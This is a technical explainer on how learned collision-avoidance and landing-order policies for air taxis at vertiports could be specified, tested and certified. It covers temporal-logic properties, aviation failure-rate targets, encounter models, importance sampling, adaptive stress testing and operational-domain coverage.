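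The learned policy did show one useful behaviour, moving away from nearby drones before a conflict existed and reacting early to distant head-on traffic. Ribeiro suggests using learning for decisions that have no clear rule, such as which intruder to avoid first or when to return to the original path, and using geometry to calculate the exact manoeuvre.

Hand-written rules don't always outperform learned policies. Those in Sharifi and colleagues' study led to more NMACs than the learned policy did, but unlike MVP, they were limited to speed changes on fixed routes. MVP is the more relevant comparison for open airspace where aircraft can turn, as they do around the vertiport.

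### Why avoiding one aircraft can create a new conflict

Geometric methods work best with two aircraft. With several intruders, MVP calculates a velocity change for each and adds them up. Suppose one intruder will pass 50 m to the ownship's right and another 50 m to its left, both in 15.4 seconds. The two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the ownship flies straight on. Both conflicts remain unless the intruders turn away.

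Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025), in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with ACAS-Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its tables give the expected cost of each turn against a single intruder. With more than one intruder, the official method adds the costs and picks the turn with the lowest total. An invented example shows how this can fail:

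| Action | Cost against intruder 1 | Cost against intruder 2 | Sum | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fly straight | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Turn right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the costs for the two intruders favours a turn that works very well against one but very badly against the other. Choosing the action whose higher cost against either intruder is lowest would keep the aircraft flying straight.

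Roux and colleagues simulated two to eight aircraft heading for the centre of a circle, running each method 50,000 times for each number of aircraft. With two aircraft, no method led to an NMAC. With more than three, adding the costs was worse than turning at random. With three to five, a simple priority rule that let only one aircraft in a conflicting pair turn worked best. With more than six, minimising the worst cost, with more weight given to closer intruders, was better. Roux and colleagues take the failures as a reason to use learned policies, but they did not test one.

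Conflicts can also spread. An aircraft that turns away from one intruder may enter the path of another, which then has to turn as well. Detours also keep aircraft in the air for longer, which gives them more opportunities to meet. Ribeiro measures this with the domino effect parameter:

DEP = (C_on − C_off) / C_off

C_on is the number of conflicts when aircraft manoeuvre to avoid each other, and C_off is the number when they don't. If avoidance raises the number from 1,000 to 1,500, the parameter is 0.5. The traffic may still be safer, because the aircraft can resolve most of the additional conflicts, but each aircraft has less free space to do so.

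Arriving aircraft have particularly little free space. In Ribeiro's training simulations, circles with a radius of 50 m around the drones would cover about 0.9% of the area. Around the vertiport, circles with a radius of 100 m around 24 other aircraft would cover up to 37.5%, or about 40 times as much. The shortest way out of one conflict will often lead into another. The learned arrival policy avoids many conflicts before they start, because the aircraft circle in the same direction. An operator could also prescribe that direction for aircraft using MVP, so a fair comparison would have to give both methods the same circular flow.

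## Which safety properties would have to be shown?

A fair comparison between the learned policy and MVP would also need a definition of "safe" that applies to both. A certifying authority needs requirements that every flight must satisfy, stated precisely enough for a computer to check them against a recorded flight. Accident counts are not enough, because they only describe how a method has behaved so far.

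### Five properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every moment from now on. F p means that p holds now or at some later moment. p U q means that q eventually happens and p holds until then. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then". For any two different aircraft i and j, the arrival task needs five properties:

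| Property | In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Two aircraft are always at least D apart | G (distance(i, j) ≥ D) |
| Landing zone | Two aircraft are never in the landing zone together | G ¬(zone(i) ∧ zone(j)) |
| Containment | An aircraft stays inside the circle until it lands | G (flying(i) → radius(i) ≤ 800 m) |
| Energy | Every aircraft that enters lands before it uses its energy reserve | G (enters(i) → (energy(i) > reserve(i)) U landed(i)) |
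| Robustness | If faults and errors stay within stated limits, the other properties still hold | G limits → (the four properties above) |

Waltz and colleagues in effect set D at 100 m. The formula uses true positions, but the aircraft have only measured ones. If each measured position can be wrong by up to 20 m, the measured positions of two aircraft must be at least 140 m apart to guarantee a true distance of at least 100 m. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so with them one can show only that the property holds with some probability.

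The training reward has terms for separation, the landing zone and containment, but none for energy. A property that has a term may still not be tested. For containment, Waltz and colleagues did not count how often aircraft left the circle, although they did count accidents, incidents and entries without the landing signal. The network was also given little training in returning from outside the circle, because the training simulator restarted any aircraft that strayed more than 1,200 m from the centre.

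The robustness property needs stated limits. Suppose a helicopter ignores the other traffic and flies straight at an arriving aircraft at 60 m/s. Flying at 13 m/s and turning at 5° a second, the aircraft needs about 14 seconds to move 100 m sideways, and the helicopter covers 850 m in that time. No policy could keep the two apart without enough warning, so the limits must include a minimum detection range. They must also state how many aircraft may fail at once and what a failed aircraft might do. A designer could reasonably accept a smaller D in these cases, but must choose it in advance.

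### Aircraft that circle for ever never collide

Separation, containment and the landing-zone rule are safety properties, which means that nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, for instance that every aircraft lands:

G (enters(i) → F landed(i))

A recording can disprove a safety property by showing the moment when two aircraft came too close, but no finite recording can disprove the liveness property, because an aircraft still circling at the end might land later. Adding a deadline makes the liveness property possible to disprove. For example, "Every aircraft lands within 600 seconds" is false once an aircraft has been in the circle for 601 seconds. A battery provides a natural deadline, so a recording can also disprove the energy property.

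A proof that a policy keeps aircraft apart (safety) is of little use without a proof that they also land (liveness), because a policy can achieve one at the expense of the other. If all the aircraft follow one ring at the same speed and never turn towards the pad, they satisfy all three safety properties until their batteries run out. Aircraft that all fly straight to the pad arrive quickly but collide. Training can produce the first behaviour. In the 2023 air taxi study with fixed routes, heavy traffic could lead the aircraft to hold in the air for ever.

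In an emergency, the properties can contradict each other. If an aircraft breaks down on the only pad, the next one must not enter the landing zone, leave the circle, or stay until it uses its reserve. The specification needs another option, such as permission to divert to a different site, and the containment property then needs an exception for diverting aircraft. The arrival study does not include diversions.

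### Does the nearest-first rule pass?

The rule that gives the landing signal to the closest aircraft violates the liveness property. If one aircraft circles 700 m from the centre while several others circle at 600 m, one of the others is closer whenever the pad becomes free. If new arrivals keep joining the inner ring, the outer aircraft never receives the signal. Nothing prompts it to move inwards either, because the network's input includes neither the aircraft's charge nor its waiting time.

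Waltz and colleagues mention two alternatives, first in, first out and lowest battery first, for when the aircraft have the necessary information. First in, first out limits the wait. An aircraft could apply it from its own observations, by noting which aircraft are in the circle when it enters and waiting until they have all landed. In the light-traffic tests, one landing cycle took about 105 seconds, so an aircraft with four others ahead of it would land within about 525 seconds. The cycle might be somewhat longer under this rule, because the next aircraft in line isn't always the closest.

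A first-in, first-out landing order can still leave the aircraft with the least charge until last. Landing that aircraft first avoids this but requires the aircraft to share their charge levels. Each aircraft should already have its own charge level on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the charge of each propulsion battery among the data that a flight recorder should store, in its certification rules for aircraft that take off and land vertically (*Easy Access Rules for small category VCA*, 2024).

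No landing rule can satisfy the energy property if too many aircraft enter. In the main tests, aircraft arrived at least six times as fast as they could land. If every aircraft arrives with enough energy for ten minutes of flight above its reserve, first in, first out with a 105-second cycle can guarantee a landing to only five aircraft at a time. The busiest tests had about 25 in the circle. The pre-arrival service would have to keep the number of aircraft within this limit, so any safety argument for the policy would have to cover that service too.

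The nearest-first rule also needs the aircraft to agree on which one is closest. As an illustration, take two aircraft that are 300 m and 310 m from the vertiport. Each estimates both distances, and all four estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 m. The error in the difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28 m. The closer aircraft correctly concludes that it is closer with a probability of 64%, and the other wrongly concludes the same about itself with a probability of 36%. This gives four possible outcomes:

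| What the aircraft conclude | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the closer one believes it is its turn | 41% |
| Both believe it is their turn | 23% |
| Neither believes it is its turn | 23% |
| Only the farther one believes it is its turn | 13% |

If both air taxis fly in at 13 m/s, they reach the landing zone within a second of each other and break the landing-zone property, but if neither does, the pad stays empty.

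A safety margin makes the rule safer but reduces its liveness. If each aircraft claims the turn only when it appears to be at least 50 m closer than the other, the probability that both claim it falls to 0.13%, but the probability that neither does rises to 91%.

The position-error tests could not reveal this problem, because in each second all the aircraft used the same wrong positions and so agreed on the order. But shared errors would make the signal pass from one aircraft in the example to the other in 46% of the seconds if they recalculated the order every second. A practical rule would have to leave the signal with one aircraft until that aircraft has landed or given up its turn.

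Collision avoidance systems on airliners avoid this kind of disagreement by using a fixed number instead of a measurement. When two equipped aircraft meet, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first, then sends the other a restriction such as "do not climb" (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Arriving aircraft could use the same addresses to settle ties, for example when two enter the circle in the same second, but they would still need a way to cope with lost messages.

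Waltz and colleagues suggest that future aircraft might communicate and decide the landing order themselves, without a fixed rule. This could produce better sequences, but the safety property that depends most on agreement between aircraft would then rest on a network's output instead of a rule that anyone can analyse on paper.

### How aviation measures collision risk

A loss of separation is a breach of the separation property, so what counts as one depends on D. The studies of learned separation use values of D from 50 m to more than 9 km, so their loss-of-separation rates can't be compared directly.

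Crewed aviation has a more standard definition of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). According to Katz and colleagues, two aircraft have an NMAC when they come within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically at the same time. These distances reflect the size of conventional aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. Simulators count NMACs instead of collisions so they can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Katz and colleagues put the probability that an NMAC is also a collision at less than 0.1.

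By this definition, the arrival study's separation threshold is too small for passenger aircraft. All its arrivals fly at one altitude, so any two that come within 152 m of each other have an NMAC, but the study counts an incident only within 100 m. Twenty-five aircraft spaced evenly around a ring of 600 m radius are only 150 m apart, so each would have a permanent NMAC with both its neighbours. A vertiport for air taxis would need a larger ring, fewer aircraft, several altitudes or a justified smaller NMAC distance.

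The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio above 1 means that the system increases the risk. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. These factors correspond to risk ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016, though for collisions rather than NMACs.

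A low ratio doesn't by itself show that the system is safe. It doesn't distinguish NMACs that the system failed to prevent from new ones that it caused. It also depends on the baseline traffic. If all arriving aircraft in the baseline fly straight to the pad, almost any avoidance method will have an excellent ratio. Nor does the ratio measure the absolute level of risk. If a vertiport would have one NMAC per 100 flight hours without the system, a ratio of 0.05 still leaves one per 2,000 hours. If a tenth of those are collisions, there would be one collision per 20,000 hours.

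For comparison, Katz and colleagues report roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners worldwide, and one per 4 million for general aviation in the United States.

*Adaptive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution* (Fremond, Xu and Inalhan, 2024) applies the safety standards for collision avoidance systems to a learned method for resolving conflicts between cruising aircraft. Learned and conventional methods can therefore be compared on the same measure. But an arrival policy provides separation, not last-resort collision avoidance, so a ratio that meets those standards may not be good enough for an arrival policy.

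### How rare must a failure be?

Certification starts with engineers listing the ways a function could fail, called failure conditions, and classifying each by the severity of its consequences. The severity determines how often the failure is allowed to occur and the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must work on the software and electronics involved.

| Severity | Permitted likelihood | DAL |
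|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable, and never the result of a single failure | A |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | B |
| Major | Remote | C |
| Minor | Probable | D |
| No safety effect | No limit | E |

EASA's *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024) applies the limits for catastrophic, hazardous and major failures to aircraft with up to nine passenger seats and a take-off mass of up to 5,700 kg. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over cities must meet its stricter "Enhanced" category, which requires that they can continue safely to a vertiport after a failure. The condition also requires enough stored energy for "a sufficient reserve based on a standard flight", but does not specify the reserve in minutes.

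EASA states these limits in words. The best-known figures come from the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *AC 25.1309-1*, which sets the average probability per flight hour below 10⁻⁵ for each major failure condition and below 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic one. The guidance also links the five severities to DAL A to E.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year for 20 years accumulates 40 million flight hours. Over that time, the expected number of occurrences of a given failure is about 400 at the limit for major failures and 0.04 at the limit for catastrophic failures. This agrees with ASTM's *F3230-21a*, a standard for small aircraft, which defines an extremely improbable event as one that nobody expects during the entire life of all aircraft of a type.

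The FAA may not apply the large-aeroplane figures to every air taxi. Its *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, issued in July 2025, contains criteria for battery-powered aircraft with up to six passenger seats and weighing up to 12,500 pounds (5,670 kg). It also refers to a separate policy on a "safety continuum" for powered-lift aircraft, under which the required level of safety should depend on an aircraft's size and use. The FAA expects at least 300 hours of flight testing for reliability as a starting point, which is far too little to measure a rate near 10⁻⁹.

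The requirements for the network depend on the design of the whole aircraft and its surroundings, because these determine how severe a wrong turn by the arrival policy would be. If nothing else could prevent the resulting collision, the wrong turn would be catastrophic. The policy would then need DAL A, and no single failure could be allowed to cause a collision. A second copy of the network would not meet that condition, because both copies would choose the same wrong turn. If an independent system could reliably correct the turn, the failure might only reduce the safety margin, and a lower severity could be justified.

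### From an aircraft target to a requirement on a network

A DAL does not specify how often software may fail. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that existing standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. Hardware can break at random, but a program with an error fails every time the same conditions recur. Developers therefore follow a process for finding and removing errors, which becomes stricter as the severity of a potential failure rises.

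This approach only partly suits neural networks. Like conventional software, a trained network gives the same output for the same input. But even a carefully developed network will give wrong outputs for some inputs, and more careful programming will not remove these errors. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the probability of encountering such an input in operation, and expects authorities to require a numerical target for machine-learned components as well as a DAL.

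Pai shows how to derive such a target for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign at an airport. A neural network looks for the sign in camera images. The calculation has five steps:

1. A missing or false warning is a minor failure, because the pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign. Its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, divides this limit among the components. Missed signs may account for 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
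3. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so the limit for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴.
4. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses a sign if the network fails on seven or more images.
5. If p is the probability of failure on one image, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12. This stays within the limit as long as p is no more than about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1.

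A network that misses one image in ten can thus be part of a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. But this depends heavily on the images being independent, and they are not, because fog or glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, if the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges the dependence and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. Developers must test the complete system on realistic image sequences, not just on single images.

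The minor severity in the first step also makes the example much easier than an air taxi arrival, where there may be no pilot to notice a mistake. Suppose the probability of a collision between arriving aircraft must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and a flight lasts 30 minutes. If the arrival were allowed all of the flight's collision risk, collisions would have to be rarer than one in 2 billion arrivals. If one NMAC in ten were a collision, NMACs would have to be rarer than one in 200 million arrivals. A vertiport with 40 landings an hour for 16 hours a day would take about 850 years to handle 200 million arrivals. The true limit on NMACs might be stricter still, because aircraft at the same altitude can't miss each other vertically, so more of their NMACs may be collisions.

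Turning this into an error rate for the network is harder than in Pai's example. A sign is either present or not, so each image has a correct answer. An arriving aircraft can often choose among many acceptable turns, and one poor turn may do no harm if the next few correct it. Each turn also changes what the network observes a second later, so its errors can't be combined as if they were independent votes. A useful requirement would apply to whole manoeuvres, for example by limiting the probability that two aircraft lose separation within the next minute, given their current positions and speeds.

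The landing signal is closer to Pai's example, because there is always a correct answer to whose turn it is. Engineers could give it a numerical limit and work back to the position accuracy and message reliability that the aircraft need. The European aviation standards organisation EUROCAE (2026) has published an updated guide, ED-300A, to the earlier part of this work. It uses an example vertical take-off aircraft to show how failure conditions at aircraft level lead to requirements for individual systems.

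## How much can simulation testing prove?

A developer can check a policy against a numerical limit by running it many times in simulation and counting the failures. But even if there are no failures, the true failure rate could still fall within a range of values, and that range is wide for the 2024 arrival tests.

### What zero accidents means

Suppose every run has the same unknown probability p of an accident, and the runs don't affect one another. The probability that n runs all end without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious upper limit for p is the value at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

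(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3 / n

Waltz and colleagues had no accidents after they added the gate check. If they repeated all 180 runs, then by the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the accident rate is 3/180, or about 1.7% per run, with 95% confidence. This is an average over light and heavy traffic. For the 90 or so runs with at least 20 aircraft, the limit is 3.3%.

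Aviation safety limits are set per flight hour. The simulations covered about 650 aircraft-hours, estimated by interpolating between the average airspace times for 5 and 30 aircraft, then multiplying by the number of aircraft and by 30 runs per level. The upper limit on the accident rate is then 3/650, or about 5 accidents per 1,000 aircraft-hours.

The policy would need about 3 billion hours without an accident to support a limit of one accident in a billion hours. The world's jet airliners fly roughly 75 million hours a year, according to Katz and colleagues, so they would take 40 years to fly 3 billion hours. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the network would restart the count.

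A simulator could get through 3 billion hours much faster. At one command a second, those hours contain about 11 trillion commands. If each takes 3 milliseconds to compute, the whole run would take about 1,000 years on one processor, or a week on 50,000. That would be expensive but possible, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

The biggest obstacle is the assumption that simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The main arrival tests had evenly spaced arrivals, no wind and exact positions. When Waltz and colleagues added position errors with a standard deviation of 100 m, accidents returned. Rare hazards missing from the simulator also matter. If one real flight hour in a million includes such a hazard, and 1% of those hours end in an accident, the hazard alone adds 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, which is ten times the limit. More simulation would not reveal the problem unless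 it included the hazard.

### Learning from recorded encounters

Developers of collision avoidance systems for airliners make their simulations realistic with encounter models, which are probability distributions over the ways aircraft come close to each other. Simulations that start from an encounter also avoid simulating the time aircraft spend alone in empty airspace.

Katz and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. Researchers picked out the encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks, which record how each variable depends on others. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other generates the changes from one moment to the next. Modelling the variables together preserves real patterns, such as aircraft flying faster at higher altitudes.

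Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results from such simulations for TCAS and its successor, ACAS X:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS | NMAC probability, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5.96 million | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

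ACAS X was safer than the other system on all three sets of encounters. But its probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) differed by a factor of about 100 between the first set and the third, far more than the difference between the two systems. The absolute result therefore depends largely on which encounters are chosen. These probabilities are per encounter, so converting them into a rate per flight hour requires knowing how often such encounters happen.

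Nobody can yet build an equivalent model for air taxi arrivals, because there is no regular air taxi traffic to record. An encounter model exists for urban air mobility aircraft, but Katz and colleagues note that models of new aircraft types have to rely on expert knowledge where data are lacking. The encounter model also generates each aircraft's path independently, whereas arriving aircraft head for the same pad and react to one another.

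Good recordings of piloted air taxis on fixed routes could provide realistic arrival times, winds and position errors, but the simulator would still have to generate the encounters by running the arrival policy. This is because the policy largely creates its own encounters, since its earlier turns determine which aircraft meet later.

Flight tests can check the simulator. For the version of ACAS X that replaces TCAS, developers flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to correct their simulation tools. Pilots later flew with it across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and in how it tracks other aircraft. Neither programme was long enough to measure a collision rate. A similar test for arrivals could compare the tracks of a few full-size aircraft, flown in real wind, with the simulated tracks.

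### Making rare failures common

Realistic simulations contain few failures. If a failure has probability p, an estimate from n independent runs has a relative error of about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If p is 10⁻⁹, seeing that many failures takes about 100 billion runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures common and then correcting for it. The simulator draws the random disturbances x from a distorted distribution q(x) instead of the realistic one, p(x), and gives each failure a weight:

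estimated probability = (1/n) Σ p(xₖ) / q(xₖ), summed over the runs that fail

For example, suppose an NMAC happens only if a position error exceeds 100 m in one direction, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 m. The probability of an NMAC is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 350 million ordinary runs. If the simulator draws errors centred on 100 m instead of zero, half the runs end in an NMAC. A failure with an error of exactly 100 m then has a weight of 0.0000037, and about 570 runs give the same precision.

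This works because the example specifies where the failures are. If the policy also fails in some other situation that q rarely produces, the estimate can look precise and still be far too low. The cross-entropy method, which Katz and colleagues also describe, helps by refitting q over several rounds to the runs that failed or came closest to failing.

A good q is especially hard to find for arrivals. With 25 aircraft, two position coordinates each and ten minutes of flight, a run contains 30,000 random errors. If q distorts all of them, each run's weight is a product of 30,000 ratios, and a handful of runs can dominate the estimate.

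### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing drops the attempt to estimate a probability and looks for the most likely way to cause a failure. Lee and colleagues train an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a pilot's sudden turn, and its reward has three parts:

- a large fixed reward if the run ends in an NMAC;
- a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't;
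- the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance along the way.

The penalty guides the search towards near misses. The logarithms sum to the log-probability of the whole path, so among the paths that end in an NMAC, the most likely one scores highest for the adversary.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA supplied as compiled programs with a hidden internal state. Their search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Replaying a sequence of seeds returns the simulator to exactly the same situation, so the search can continue from there without access to the program's internal state.

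They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found an NMAC in 18. With the same computing time, they found none using ordinary random simulation. The 18% is the search's success rate. It doesn't measure how often ACAS X fails, because the search could choose extremely unlikely disturbances. In many of these cases, one aircraft crossed the other's altitude during the five seconds before its pilot responded, so the advice to climb or descend came too late.

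With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 25 of 100 encounters. Some revealed a weakness in ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level and lets them climb or descend around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

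The method can also compare two systems by searching for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths that led to an NMAC with ACAS X, the newer system, but not with TCAS. They found 39 when they searched for the reverse, and ACAS X was safer overall.

The arrival policy would suit such a search because Waltz and colleagues have published their code and the trained network is deterministic. An adversary could choose the gates, entry times, speeds and position errors, or look for arrivals in which the learned policy fails and the geometric method MVP does not. But a search that found no failures would prove little. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where their search found no NMAC, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed one or none was possible.

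### Covering the operating conditions

Tests can also miss a whole class of conditions. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA therefore asks developers to show that their test data cover the entire operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. In three 2026 papers, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tries to develop a procedure for showing this. The papers use VCAS and HCAS, experimental neural networks that give vertical and horizontal advice in the style of ACAS X.

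One difficulty is stating the domain at all. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded operation. Each recorded state i gives any new state x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined affinity is:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

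Two recorded states with affinities of 0.5 give a combined affinity of 0.75. A state belongs to the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues used held-out data to set this threshold so that about 10% of genuine operating states would fall outside the domain.

Researchers built domains from 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, then compared them with the known domains on a million test states. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were correct. But at the chosen threshold it recognised only 59% of the valid states for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. A simpler method, which draws the smallest convex shape around the data, accepted 55% of test states from a region that should have been excluded. The new method accepted 4%, or about 0.5% when it was also given examples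 from that region.

Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous state that occurs in the recordings stays inside the domain. For arrivals, the reasoning could also be circular, because the only available data come from simulation. A domain built from them would leave out whatever the simulator leaves out, including wind.

Once a domain exists, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide it into bins and check that the tests reach every combination. VCAS has five inputs, which they divide into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, or 55,296,000 combinations. They fix two inputs, the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice, which leaves 192,000. They then remove states in which a conflict is physically out of reach.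 With t seconds left until the closest point of approach, the altitude difference matters only up to:

h = 100 + 53.3 × t feet, but no more than 1,500 feet

The 100 feet is the vertical distance for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and 53.3 feet per second is the ownship's greatest vertical speed. At 10 seconds, for example, only altitude differences up to 633 feet count. Removing states with larger differences, along with those in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, leaves 76,416 combinations.

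Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but reached only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%, so a large dataset can leave most of the domain untested. The method lists all the missing combinations, so developers can create tests for them. But most of the reduction came from fixing the two inputs, so even full coverage would apply only to intruders in level flight. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, since bad advice could turn them back towards each other. As Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, a bin also counts as covered after a single test, even if the network gave the wrong advice.

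Tests can reach every bin and still have the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the distribution of each input with a target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

P is the target share of each bin and Q is the observed share. The divergence is zero if P and Q match. The researchers rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure.

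| System | Input | Bins with data | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Altitude difference | 90% | 1.04 |
| VCAS | Ownship's vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 |
| VCAS | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 |
| HCAS | Distance to intruder | 100% | 0.024 |
| HCAS | Direction of intruder | 99% | 1.12 |
| HCAS | Heading difference | 95% | 1.16 |
| HCAS | Intruder's speed | 100% | 0.044 |
| HCAS | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 |

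The altitude differences filled 90% of the bins, but most were below 500 feet, while the target spread them over 2,800 feet in each direction. This mismatch may not be a flaw in the data, because the researchers chose the targets from expert knowledge instead of measured traffic, and real encounters may well cluster at small altitude differences.

The standard chi-squared test was unsuitable because its statistic χ² grows with the number of samples n. With this much data, it rejected even the nearly perfect match in the VCAS times. The researchers replaced it with Cramér's V, which they define as √(χ²/n), but their values look too small. For small mismatches, V² should be about twice the divergence. This gives a V of about 0.22 for the distance to the intruder, which would rate as a moderate match rather than an excellent one, but they report 0.021. They may also have divided by the number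 of degrees of freedom, which their discussion mentions but their formula omits.

Simulation tests cannot cover every combination of input bins for arrivals, because the arrival network has 147 inputs when there are 25 aircraft. Even with two bins per input, there are about 10⁴⁴ combinations, and ruling out 99.9% of them would still leave about 10⁴¹. Tests could cover every pair of inputs, since ten bins per input would give about a million combinations. But pairs are not enough, because whether even one intruder is on a collision course depends on its distance, direction and heading together.

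### Can a statistical certificate reach aviation's rates?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that needs no access to a network's internals. An authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input disturbances, ε, that the system must tolerate. The developer then samples the network's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no greater than δ. The guarantee is statistical, so there is a small, chosen probability that the true failure rate exceeds the bound. It covers only random disturbances within ε, not deliberate attacks or unforeseen conditions.

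The calculation uses two existing tools. RoMA takes one input, disturbs it at random many times and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win. gRoMA averages this over many inputs and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the inequality limits the probability that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by t or more:

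probability ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Levy and Perl use δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence as an example and note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance. Setting its right-hand side to 0.01 and t to 10⁻⁹ gives n ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million inputs a second, this would take about 73,000 years, and each input needs its own set of disturbances. Counting failures directly would require only about 4.6 billion samples, provided none of them failed. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it doesn't account for failures being rare.

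RoMA appears to avoid large samples by extending the normal curve beyond the data. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, whereas 1,000 samples seldom go much beyond three. This relies on the curve still being accurate at six, which no test on those samples can check. If one disturbance in 100,000 triggers a completely different response, 1,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time, even though the failure rate is 10,000 times the 10⁻⁹ limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow region of failures could lead to a false certificate.

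In earlier tests on collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy is useful for common failures, so the proposal could help to certify less strict failure rates. The tests don't validate estimates near 10⁻⁹, the strictest rate in aviation. The paper illustrates the procedure with an automatic braking system for cars but reports no measured results for it.

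Applying RoMA to arrivals would require further changes. It needs a wrong answer to score, but an arriving aircraft often has many acceptable turns. The hourly limit also has to be converted to a limit per decision. Each aircraft makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so if any of them could cause a collision, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per decision.

### Copies of one policy are not independent tests

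All these calculations depend on what counts as an independent trial. Successive decisions by one aircraft aren't independent, because its position barely changes from one second to the next. Different aircraft in the same run aren't independent either, because they share one network and react to one another.

Engineers can greatly underestimate collision risk if they multiply error probabilities that are not independent. Suppose two aircraft avoid a collision if either turns correctly, and each turns wrongly in one encounter in 100,000. If their errors were independent, both would turn wrongly in one encounter in 10 billion. But two copies of one network make the same error in a symmetric encounter, so the joint error rate could be as high as one in 100,000. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the three aircraft all stayed level, which shows how identical rules can fail together even when each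 is reasonable on its own.

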